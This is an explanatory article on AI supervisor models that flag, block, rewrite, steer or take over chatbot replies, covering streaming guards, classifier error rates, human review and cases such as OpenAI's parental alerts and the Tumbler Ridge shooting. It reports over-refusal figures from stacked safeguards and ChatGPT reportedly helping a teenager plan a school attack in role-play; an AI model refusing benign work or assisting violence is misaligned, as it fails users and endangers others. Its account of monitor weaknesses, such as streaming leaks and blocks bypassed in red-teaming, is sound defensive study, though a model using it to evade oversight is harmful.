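# What an AI supervisor can do when a chatbot's response looks harmful: flag, block, rewrite, guide or take over

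## How a supervising model sits over a chatbot, and what it can do

An AI supervisor is an AI model that reads the conversation between a user and a chatbot and can intervene when a response looks harmful. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, both run such systems over their own models, and academic researchers have built one for companion apps, where the chatbot plays a friend or partner. The harms include help with a biological weapon, careless medical advice, and a companion chatbot talking a lonely user out of seeing other people. The supervisor can intervene in five main ways. It can flag the conversation for a person to review, block the response, rewrite it, give the chatbot guidance for writing a better one, or take over the reply.

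These options differ in how much harm they prevent and in how they affect the much larger number of people who asked for nothing harmful. Both effects depend on when the supervisor can act.

### The path of one message

Suppose a user tells a health chatbot that she forgot her blood pressure tablet this morning and asks whether she can take two tonight. Before the chatbot answers, the supervisor reads her message (the input check) and lets it through because it is an ordinary patient question. The chatbot drafts a response saying that two should be fine, without asking which medicine she takes or at what strength. The supervisor reads the draft (the output check), and if it finds nothing wrong, the draft appears on her screen (delivery).

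The input check can't catch this, because the harm is in the answer. An output check that sees only the answer would struggle too, since "yes, two should be fine" could be a reply to a harmless question. The supervisor has to read the draft together with the question, but developers disagree about whether it should. *Using LLMs to moderate LLMs*, a blog post by Faieq, Sartori and Woodruff for the technology company TELUS Digital, describes a supervisor that sees only the output. The reason given is that a malicious user could otherwise write a message that manipulates the supervisor as well.

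Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) took the opposite approach in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They built an "exchange classifier", which assesses the prompt and then judges each stretch of the response in light of it. Testers trying to break it found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, about half the rate for an older design with separate input and output checks (13 in 695,000). The counts are small, and the new design also used a larger model to check the output, so the added context may not explain all of the improvement. But to judge a draft like the one about the tablets, a supervisor would probably need to see the question.

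### Five actions, one careless draft

The five actions, defined a little more exactly:

- To flag is to mark the conversation for a person to review, without changing what the user sees.
- To block is to withhold the response or cut it off, usually with a fixed message in its place.
- To rewrite is to replace the draft with an edited version from the supervisor or from a separate rewriting model.
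- Guidance injection adds instructions to the chatbot's context (the text it works from), so that the chatbot writes its own, safer response.
- A takeover hands the reply, or the rest of the conversation, to another model or to a person. A takeover in which a less capable model re-runs the flagged request is a fallback.

If the supervisor only flags the draft, the woman reads that two tablets are fine and may well take them. A reviewer sees the exchange later and can correct the chatbot's instructions for the next patient. If the supervisor blocks the draft, she reads that the chatbot cannot help with this question. She is spared the bad advice but still doesn't know what to do tonight, and she may guess.

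The supervisor could rewrite the response to tell her not to double up to make up for a missed dose unless her prescriber or the leaflet says so, and to ring a pharmacist if she is unsure. This is probably what she needed, but nobody has checked the new text unless the system also checks its supervisor. With guidance injection, the supervisor adds a note that the user wants to double a dose, and that the chatbot should find out which medicine it is and not approve the plan. The chatbot then writes a new reply itself. It might ask her for the name on the packet, though it may also follow the note badly. In a takeover, a stronger model or a pharmacist on duty answers her instead.

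The Chinese retailer Alibaba has used human takeover in its customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes the system, in which an algorithm monitors AI-run chats for signs that the service is about to fail. When it detects them, a human worker takes over the chat and completes it. The system dealt with the risk of customer dissatisfaction rather than injury.

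### Before, during and after delivery

A supervisor can take any of the five actions if the system holds back the complete draft until the supervisor has finished with it. The user then has to wait for both the whole response and the check. Faieq and colleagues limit their supervisor to a single word, True or False, partly to keep that delay short. When no one is waiting for an immediate reply, a person can do part of the checking. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026) describes a design in which reviewers approve, edit or send back AI-written medication instructions when automated signals cannot guarantee that the instructions are safe.

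Many chat products avoid the delay by streaming, which means showing each token (a word or piece of a word) as the chatbot produces it. The supervisor then has to judge an unfinished response again and again, and this gets expensive if every verdict means writing out a label. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a small output guard with openly available weights, gets round this by reading a number off its own internal state instead. At each token $t$ it computes

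$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh_t + b)_{\text{unsafe}}$$

where $h_t$ is the guard's internal state after reading the prompt and the first $t$ tokens of the response, and $W$ and $b$ are values fixed in training. Since $h_t$ depends only on what came before, a single pass over the response gives a verdict for every point at which the system might stop it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's most capable widely released model, describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations in higher-risk uses. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses streaming while a separate check determines whether to block the rest or let it resume. A harmless user flagged by mistake may therefore notice only a pause. However, no classifier solves the problem that streaming can show harmful advice before the response is stopped.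 Cutting off the rest achieves very little if the user has already read "yes, two should be fine".

Once a response has been delivered, the supervisor can only affect what happens next. OpenAI runs one such monitor over Astra to look for signs that the model is acting outside the user's instructions when it uses tools. The monitor runs alongside the model and can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can happen before it intervenes. Slower reviews of whole accounts come later and can lead to a restriction or a ban.

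| Action | Before delivery | During streaming | After delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Block | Withholds the whole response | Cuts off the part not yet shown | Stops later responses only |
| Rewrite | Replaces the whole draft | Changes the part not yet shown | Can only send a correction |
| Guidance injection | Chatbot drafts again | Chatbot restarts from the pause | Shapes the next response |
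| Takeover | Another model or a person replies | Another model or a person continues | Covers the rest of the conversation |

A real system can use several timings at once. OpenAI scans messages and responses as they come, pauses some streams, and reviews accounts afterwards.

### Counting the supervisor's mistakes

Suppose another patient, whose doctor doubled his dose yesterday, asks whether to swallow both tablets together. The chatbot tells him to follow the new prescription. A supervisor that reacts to any mention of a doubled dose will wrongly treat this exchange as harmful, and any action it takes will be unnecessary.

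In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) built a supervisor called SHIELD from a general language model and written instructions. They tested it on five chatbots' replies to 100 invented prompts about emotional dependence, manipulation and similar problems. One of the researchers, a clinician with experience as a psychotherapist, judged which exchanges were actually inappropriate.

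| | SHIELD intervened | SHIELD did nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 38 | 26 | 64 |
| Harmless exchanges | 22 | 411 | 433 |

The supervisor detected 38 of 64 harmful cases, a sensitivity of 59%. It wrongly treated 22 of 433 harmless cases as harmful, a false positive rate of 5%. Of its 60 interventions, 38 were on harmful cases, a precision of 63%.

Precision is the figure most likely to mislead, because it depends on how common harm is. In this test, about one exchange in eight was harmful. If only one in a thousand were harmful and SHIELD's error rates stayed the same, then in 100,000 exchanges it would catch about 59 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so precision would drop to around 1%. A supervisor for ordinary traffic needs a false positive rate far below 5%. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe flagged 0.05% of real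 traffic, counting both true and false alarms, though it screens for a much narrower set of harms, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Over-refusal means refusing or restricting a harmless request. It differs from a false positive, because a false positive that leads only to a flag refuses nobody, and a chatbot can over-refuse without a supervisor. When the chatbot and the supervisor are both strict, their refusals add up. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on and counted refusals by either one. The system refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. It also allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%, so over-refusals rose from about 1 in 100 to nearly 5 in 100. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had warned users that the checks may slow or stop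 legitimate work, including work that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity. How suspicious the supervisor should be before it acts depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

The share of harm that a supervisor prevents is its sensitivity multiplied by the share of detected cases in which its action works, so it can never be higher than the sensitivity. SHIELD's headline result, a fall in concerning content from 12.9% to 5.2%, is exactly at that limit because Ben-Zion and colleagues count every detected case as solved, so the remaining 5.2% is the 26 missed cases. But SHIELD's action was to add a warning message to the exchange, and since the prompts were invented, there were no users on whom to test whether a warning helps.

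Stronger monitors also miss some harmful cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's monitor had a sensitivity of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. Even if the system had blocked everything the monitor flagged, it would have let through almost a fifth of the harmful cybersecurity cases in the test. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so these figures are not estimates for everyday traffic.

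### Which model should supervise?

The most obvious arrangement is a strong model supervising a weaker one. The chatbot has to answer every message, so using a cheap, fast model for it saves money and time, and the expensive model is used only where it matters. OpenAI has published sample code for voice agents that work this way. In its "Chat-Supervisor" pattern, a fast voice model talks with the user and handles basic tasks, while a more intelligent text model handles tool use and harder responses, which adds a small delay. The pattern is meant to improve the answers rather than make them safe, but the same savings apply to a safety supervisor.

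The arrangement assumes that the stronger model is the better judge. Some support for this comes from research on the opposite case, in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight skill as rising with general capability between a floor and a ceiling. It estimates that oversight of a considerably stronger system would succeed between 9% and 52% of the time, depending on which of four games the models played. But moderating a chatbot is not much like those games, and the direct evidence supports the assumption less. When Ben-Zion and colleagues swapped the model inside SHIELD, Claude Sonnet 4 left concerning content in 7.0% of exchanges, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, left it in 5.2%. Changing the instructions made a bigger difference, with 5.2% remaining when they fully defined each risk and 9.0% when they only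 named the risks. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) also detected no link between capability and missed cases across nine language-model monitors, though a sample that small could only have revealed a large effect.

Another assumption is that the supervisor has enough information. In the dose example, it has no information about which tablet the woman takes, and a bigger model would not have it either. OpenAI notes that in conversations about self-harm or violence, the user's intent typically becomes clear only from the whole exchange.

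The supervisor also has to be reliable. It can crash, a user can manipulate it, and it may share the chatbot's blind spots if both were trained on similar data. OpenAI trains Astra's own biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request.

Many deployed detectors are smaller than the model they watch. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that the guard models in common use have between 1 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which is small compared with current chatbots. Anthropic's exchange classifier was a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and it guarded the much larger Claude Opus 4. A smaller model can be just as good at this job. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, a specialised 20-billion-parameter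 monitor scores about level with the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking on two moderation benchmarks, and OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better still.

Developers often put detectors in a cascade, where a cheap model checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. The first model can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal. In a system from Cunningham and colleagues, the first model cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic, so the second model accounted for less than a quarter of the total running cost. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) comes in two sizes for similar reasons, with a 0.8-billion-parameter model for checking every request and a 4-billion-parameter model for ambiguous ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026)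 discusses an even cheaper first stage, a simple probe that reads the chatbot's internal activations and passes requests to a language model when needed.

A small detector can trigger a flag or a block, but it may be unable to do anything more. *HaloGuard 2.0* has had its text-generating part removed, so even if it detected the problem in the advice about the tablets, another model would have to rewrite it. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work this way for teams of AI agents: a simple filter with no language model checks for problems, and only if it finds one does a language model choose whether to approve the step, offer guidance, correct the information or have it verified. The same division for the health chatbot would have a small classifier detect the doubled dose and a larger model or a pharmacist decide what the woman should read.

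## Flagging a conversation for human review

Flagging is the simplest of the five actions because the supervisor only has to pick out the conversations a person should read. It doesn't have to stop the chatbot or write anything.

### From a score to a decision

The supervisor scores each conversation for how likely it is to involve serious harm. If the score passes a threshold the developer set, the conversation goes into a queue. A reviewer reads it and then does nothing, restricts the user's account, alerts a parent or contacts the authorities.

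OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews ChatGPT users who may be planning violence. Automated systems look for suspicious activity using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and a technique that recognises copies of known files. Because software can detect a worrying signal but miss what the user meant, trained staff then read the flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for closer investigation, though only a limited number of cases go that far. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

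OpenAI has taken a different approach to users who may hurt themselves. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Adults can now name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may notify if it sees a serious risk of suicide, and parents of teenagers can receive alerts.

### What a flag can still prevent

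Since the user has already received the reply, flagging can only prevent later harm, and its value depends on how long the user waits before acting.

Human review sometimes happens early enough for the police to step in. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a 25-year-old man in Florida who told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He planned to wait for her in the car park of a sports centre. OpenAI detected the conversation, reviewed it and reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to local investigators. The deadline he had given left them time to act, and they arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, so it is hard to know whether he would have carried out the plan.

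Flagging a conversation doesn't stop the chatbot from contributing to the harm. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* describes a case from a Wall Street Journal investigation, about a Texas teenager who role-played shooting his classmates. ChatGPT reportedly played along in sessions lasting hours and advised him on where to enter the building. If a supervisor had only flagged the first of those messages, the chatbot would have kept helping him while the case waited for review.

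Flagging has the advantage of leaving harmless conversations alone. A novelist might ask how a character would plan a school shooting. Blocking the replies would interrupt her work, but if the supervisor only flags the conversation, she gets her answers and a reviewer closes the case the next day. Because a mistaken flag does much less harm than a mistaken block, the developer can set a lower threshold for flagging than for any action that changes the reply, and catch more of the serious cases. How low the threshold can go depends largely on how much the reviewers can read.

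### The review load

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 10,000 is serious, which makes 1,000 serious conversations. The supervisor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. (All of these figures are invented.) Each day it flags

$$0.8 \times 1{,}000 + 0.001 \times 9{,}999{,}000 \approx 800 + 10{,}000 = 10{,}800$$

conversations. Only about 7% of them are serious. At ten minutes each, they take 1,800 hours to read, or 225 eight-hour shifts every day. The 800 serious conversations would fill only 17 of those shifts, and reviewers would spend the other 208 on people who had done nothing wrong. The supervisor would still miss 200 serious cases.

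The best way to reduce the load is to remove false alarms before they reach a person. A developer could train a better supervisor, or put a more accurate model between the supervisor and the reviewers. The last row of this table assumes that the extra model removes 90% of the false alarms but also 5% of the serious cases.

| Set-up | Flags a day | Serious share | Serious cases missed | Eight-hour shifts |
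|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor as above | 10,800 | 7% | 200 | 225 |
| False positive rate halved | 5,800 | 14% | 200 | 121 |
| Second model checks each flag | 1,760 | 43% | 240 | 37 |

The second model saves 188 shifts a day but leaves another 40 serious conversations unread. Cutting each review to two minutes would also save time, as the original 10,800 flags would then need only 45 shifts. But two minutes is little time for a reviewer who has to look at the whole conversation and the user's earlier behaviour.

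### ChatGPT's parental alerts

*Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes the alerts for parents that OpenAI launched in September 2025. When automated systems detect that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. If the team finds signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. The company acknowledged that it might sometimes raise a false alarm, but thought it better to alert a parent than to stay silent.

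OpenAI has since widened the alerts. In July 2026, it announced in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* that parents would also be alerted when it deactivates a teenager's account over violent threats or acts of violence. Alerts about disordered eating followed in September. According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers check every concern about self-harm or disordered eating before an alert goes out, though the review may differ for deactivated accounts. Parents learn the type of concern and where to find support, but don't see the conversation. The alerts only work if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts, and either can unlink at any time.

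OpenAI says it strives to review notifications for its trusted contact feature for adults in under one hour. Its help page on parental controls gives no such target and warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring. But when Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation, tested the parental alerts, it also took OpenAI's target to be one hour.

The results come from *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media. The testers ran more than 4,000 prompts in all, on subjects from homework to romance. To test the parental alerts, they created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account, and played four teenagers in crisis. One was a 13-year-old who asked how to cut herself more deeply, and another was a 16-year-old who described making herself vomit up to twice a day. The conversations lasted from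 under five minutes to an hour, and all explicitly mentioned suicide, self-harm or disordered eating from the first few exchanges, but no parent account received an alert.

Older accounts produced only four alerts. In July and early August, before the launch of ChatGPT's new teen mode, the testers sent 990 prompts from one account. Psychiatrists had judged that 541 of them called for crisis resources. The account produced two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, the testers sent 450 prompts from a different account, which also produced two alerts, both within an hour of the testing on the relevant topics. Neither of the post-launch alerts gave the time of the conversation that caused it, which would make it harder for a parent to know how urgently to act.

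The institute concluded that the alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. A teenager who mentions suicide for the first time after months of using ChatGPT for homework might therefore get no more protection than the new accounts did.

OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and it updated its help page to mention a delay of up to a few hours. The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked that long and some had not. It stood by its interpretation.

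The reply explains some of the missing alerts but not all of them. Alerts about disordered eating also went live only on September 10, partway through the testing period, which could account for a few more. The institute's explanation is only one possibility. The older accounts had sent hundreds of messages about mental health, so the number of messages could matter more than the age of the account. Reviewers may also have seen some of the new conversations and decided against an alert, which an outsider couldn't distinguish from the supervisor detecting nothing. The three-day delay is more damaging, because the wait after linking can't explain it. By comparison, the institute had tested mental health apps built for teenagers in which similar messages led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

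### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The German broadcaster DW reports that she then went to a secondary school and killed five children and a teacher before taking her own life. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

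The best source for what OpenAI did is a letter that O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, sent to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral.

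Less is public about what she had written. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that she described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some saw warning signs of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the company has refused to give the messages to the government of British Columbia, so outsiders can't easily judge how clear the signs were.

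Families, survivors and the province have sued OpenAI, and their account is harsher. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports their allegations that the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team recommended a referral, and that company leaders vetoed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, has denied that the executive the plaintiffs blame took part in the original decision, and rejects the claim that the people making these decisions don't prioritise safety.

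In either version of events, the supervisor worked as intended on the suspect's first account, and the failure came afterwards. The ban also failed, because she opened a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the police had released her name.

OpenAI mainly changed its criteria for contacting the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider the risk imminent, and experts in mental health and behaviour help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary dates the work on these criteria to several months before her letter, so it probably began before the shooting. She wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police. The company also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds of its automated systems.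 *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the minister asked OpenAI to go further and re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year.

OpenAI's referrals to the police seem to have risen sharply. The Wall Street Journal's sources put the earlier number at about 15 to 30 a year. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 in the third quarter, over six times the top of that yearly range. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown of the figure. The rise may mean that OpenAI is finding more dangerous people, or that the police are visiting more harmless ones. OpenAI's regular transparency figures cover government requests for user data and reports of child exploitation, but not these referrals. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made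 over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, expects the first of a new series of safety reports in early 2027.

Most people who write about violence never commit any, so Tumbler Ridge doesn't by itself show that OpenAI should report everyone who writes like this. The company's leaders also decided against reporting the teenager in Texas, who had uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. As far as employees know, he hasn't hurt anyone. A reviewer has to decide without knowing whether the user will.

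### Reviewer error and mistaken alerts

Even accurate reviewers would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose the reviewers in the invented example recognise 90% of the serious conversations that reach them and wrongly act on 2% of the harmless ones. Each day they would act on 720 serious cases and 200 harmless ones, so more than a fifth of their interventions would be mistakes. They would also dismiss 80 serious cases that the supervisor had flagged. The supervisor would have missed another 200, so 280 of the day's 1,000 serious conversations would lead to no action.

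A reviewer can also undo a correct decision by the software. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* describes a lawsuit by a woman whose former partner used ChatGPT while harassing her. According to her complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged his account over "mass casualty weapons". The company suspended his access, then restored it after a human review. The police arrested him months later over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If the claims are true, human review made the system less safe in this case, because an automatic ban would have stayed in place.

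How much harm a mistaken alert does depends on who receives it. A needless message to a parent can lead to an awkward evening and perhaps a loss of trust, but a needless report to the police can do more harm. In the internal debate that the Wall Street Journal described, OpenAI argued that reporting too many people could itself be harmful, particularly by distressing a young person and their family when officers arrive unannounced. OpenAI requires stronger evidence before calling the police than before alerting a parent, and this is a good reason to do so.

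An alert can correctly identify a danger and still make it worse. One of the Youth AI Safety Institute's invented teenagers was a suicidal 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father. She told ChatGPT, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." The institute counts the missing alert as a failure, and for most families it would be. But alerting this girl's father could be dangerous, and a reviewer who had read the conversation should look for someone else to contact. A fully automatic system would be much more likely to miss the risk of contacting him.

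### What human review costs in privacy

That reviewer would have to read some of a teenager's most private writing. In the example with 10,800 flags, reviewers read about 10,000 harmless conversations every day. If the false alarms were spread evenly across conversations, someone who talks to the chatbot three times a day would have about one conversation a year read by a stranger. But they would mostly affect people who write about dark subjects, such as crime novelists, survivors of abuse and people who are depressed but in no danger. If they know that a reviewer might read their conversations, some of them may stop confiding in the chatbot, including a few who needed help.

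OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see, and requires them to use secure systems and keep conversations confidential. This makes leaks and misuse less likely, but a stranger still reads the conversation. In response to the Canadian case, Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that AI companies should be more open about their practices rather than report more users to the police. Openness would help the public judge whether a company's threshold is sensible. It wouldn't settle where the threshold should be, because a lower one might have caught the Tumbler Ridge suspect but would also expose many more private conversations.

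Flagging may soon disrupt harmless users' chats. In the same October announcement, OpenAI said that ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, and that it plans to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence. These changes could stop the chatbot from playing along for hours, as it reportedly did in Texas. But if the system mistakes the novelist's research for a warning sign, ChatGPT could give her worse answers for days or end the conversation.

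## Blocking a response

Once a supervisor has detected a problem, blocking the response is the most reliable of the five actions, because the software only has to keep the response off the screen. Guidance works only if the chatbot follows it, and a rewrite works only if the new text is safe.

Even blocking can go wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic paid outsiders to try to get past its safeguards. In one report that looked like a complete success, the classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a mistake in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens through.

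### Three points at which to block

The earliest a supervisor can block a response is before the chatbot has written anything. It reads the user's message and, if it judges the request too dangerous, stops the chatbot from answering. The developer doesn't pay for a response that nobody will see, and there is no harmful text to leak. But the supervisor has to guess what the chatbot would have written. If it refuses every question about doubling a dose, the woman with the blood pressure tablets gets no answer, even if the chatbot would have told her to ring a pharmacist.

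How strict to be at this point is partly a matter of philosophy. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, notes that public test sets are less consistent in labeling requests unsafe than in labeling responses unsafe. The report suggests this may be because some test sets label borderline requests safe on the assumption that the chatbot will answer safely, while others label them unsafe even though the answer might have been harmless.

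A supervisor can also wait for the finished draft and withhold it if it looks harmful. The supervisor can then judge what the chatbot actually wrote, and the user sees none of a blocked response. But all users have to wait for the draft to be finished and checked, including the great majority whose responses are fine.

Cutting off a response while it streams avoids most of that wait, but the user may already have read some of the harmful part.

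### How much text to hold back

A developer can reduce the leak by running the display slightly behind the chatbot. If the system holds back $b$ tokens and the chatbot writes $r$ tokens a second, the user waits an extra $b/r$ seconds for the first word. If the supervisor detects the harm $d$ tokens after it begins, the user sees about

$$\max(0,\ d-b)$$

tokens of harmful text. The table works this out for a 400-token response from a chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second, with a supervisor that needs 60 tokens to detect the harm. (These figures are invented.)

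| Text held back | Extra wait for the first word | Harmful text shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60 tokens |
| 40 tokens | 0.8 seconds | 20 tokens |
| 100 tokens | 2 seconds | None |
| Whole response | 8 seconds, plus the final check | None |

A short buffer gives most of the benefit if the supervisor recognises the harm early in the response, but it won't help if the supervisor only recognises the harm at the end.

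The developer also has to decide what to do with harmful text that has already appeared. The system can leave it on the screen or delete it. Deleting it stops the user from copying it or going back to it later, but she may well remember a line like "yes, two should be fine". If the response was actually harmless, deletion is also unpleasant for the user, who watches a useful answer vanish halfway through.

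Zhao and colleagues tested a 40-token buffer in a system that deletes the unsafe passage and has the chatbot try again, rather than ending the response. The retries added an average wait of about 70 tokens, or 101 when the chatbot also wrote out its reasoning. At 50 tokens a second, that would be one to two seconds.

### How early streaming guards detect harm

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard labels every token as safe, controversial or unsafe. To test its timing, people marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each of 813 responses. The guard's first alarm fell in the marked sentence in nearly 86% of them. Delaying the display by a sentence or two would therefore have hidden most of the harmful text. Responses that included the chatbot's reasoning were harder to monitor. In 569 such responses, the guard detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about two thirds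 of the time.

This test only included harmful responses, so it can't show how often the guard stops a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues don't report a false positive rate elsewhere either. They found that the streaming guard's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was on average only about two points lower than that of a version that reads the complete response. They warn that the streaming guard may miss more harmful responses and stop more harmless ones in languages with little training data.

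Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured false alarms. They trained a "streaming content monitor" on a collection of 29,000 prompts and responses with a label for every word, holding back a tenth of it for testing. The monitor stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. On average, it stopped a response after reading 18% of it.

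Those percentages measure how far the response had got when the monitor reacted, not how long the monitor took to react once the harm began. Nearly all the harmful responses in the collection came from harmful prompts, which the monitor could read. The monitor would probably react more slowly when an ordinary question, like the one about the tablets, gets a careless answer.

Li and colleagues compared their monitor with an ordinary judge trained only on complete responses. The table gives the results for the largest models they tried, which have 7 billion parameters each. Each false positive rate is 100% minus the share of harmless responses that the model correctly let through.

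| Supervisor | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, reading the complete response | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary judge, reading the response as it grows | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| Streaming content monitor | 97.2% | 2.3% |

The middle row shows that a good judge can do badly when applied to a stream. This one would have cut off more than a third of the harmless responses. The results in the bottom row look better than those in the top row, but they don't show that reading less text improves accuracy. Among the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the judge with the complete response did slightly better than the monitor, with a false positive rate of 1.9% against 2.1%.

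Streaming produces more false alarms partly because the supervisor makes so many decisions. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming guards, counts a response as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. Suppose a guard had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each token, independently of the others. Over 400 harmless tokens, the chance of at least one would be

$$1-0.999^{400}\approx 33\%.$$

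Waiting for two alarms in a row would lower the chance to about 0.04% if errors were independent. The improvement is smaller in practice, because a phrase that causes an error at one token will often cause another at the next.

Developers use several versions of this idea. The streaming Qwen3Guard waits for two alarms in a row. Anthropic trains a detector on scores averaged over 16 tokens. Li and colleagues let the developer choose how many suspicious tokens, $k$, will stop a response. As they raised $k$, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, while sensitivity fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low $k$ for children's products and a higher one for customer service, where false alarms annoy people. A higher $k$ also lets more harmful words through before the stop, unless the system holds text back.

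*Predict, Don't React* (2026) aims to avoid stopping responses too late. Its guard, StreamGuard, forecasts whether a response will become harmful, rather than looking for the point where harm starts. With a good forecast, it could stop the response before any harmful text is written. But it could also stop responses that would have turned out fine, such as an answer that describes a dangerous plan in order to warn against it.

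### Refusals and computing cost at Anthropic

A false positive rate of 2.3% would be far too high for a popular chatbot, because 23,000 of every million harmless responses would be blocked. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify than the responses in Li and colleagues' test, where more than a third of the harmless responses answered harmful prompts. Anthropic's figures come from real traffic, but its classifiers cover a much narrower set of harms.

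Sharma and colleagues built a system in 2025 with one classifier for the user's message and another that scored the response token by token and could halt it. In automated tests, the chatbot refused more than 95% of attempts to trick it, compared with 14% without the classifiers. On real Claude traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 38 more refusals in every 10,000 requests. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

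Cunningham and colleagues measured the current design's 0.05% refusal rate over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was a shadow deployment, meaning that the classifiers scored real requests without blocking any. The rate isn't directly comparable with the older design's 0.38%. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the current system refuses about a third less than that version.

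| Design | Refusals, share of traffic | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier (current) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The bigger improvement is in compute. In the current design, a probe that needs little compute sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. The 3.5 in the table compares one safeguard with another, so it doesn't mean that the system adds 3.5% to the chatbot's compute. If the older design added around 24%, the current one would add less than 1%, though this is a rough estimate because the versions and the models they guard differ.

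In return, Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals from the current design than from the two before it. Some refusals in every row are correct, so the false positive rates must be lower than these figures. These refusals add to any from the chatbot itself, which matters more when a developer stacks several safeguards.

### Where a block fails the user

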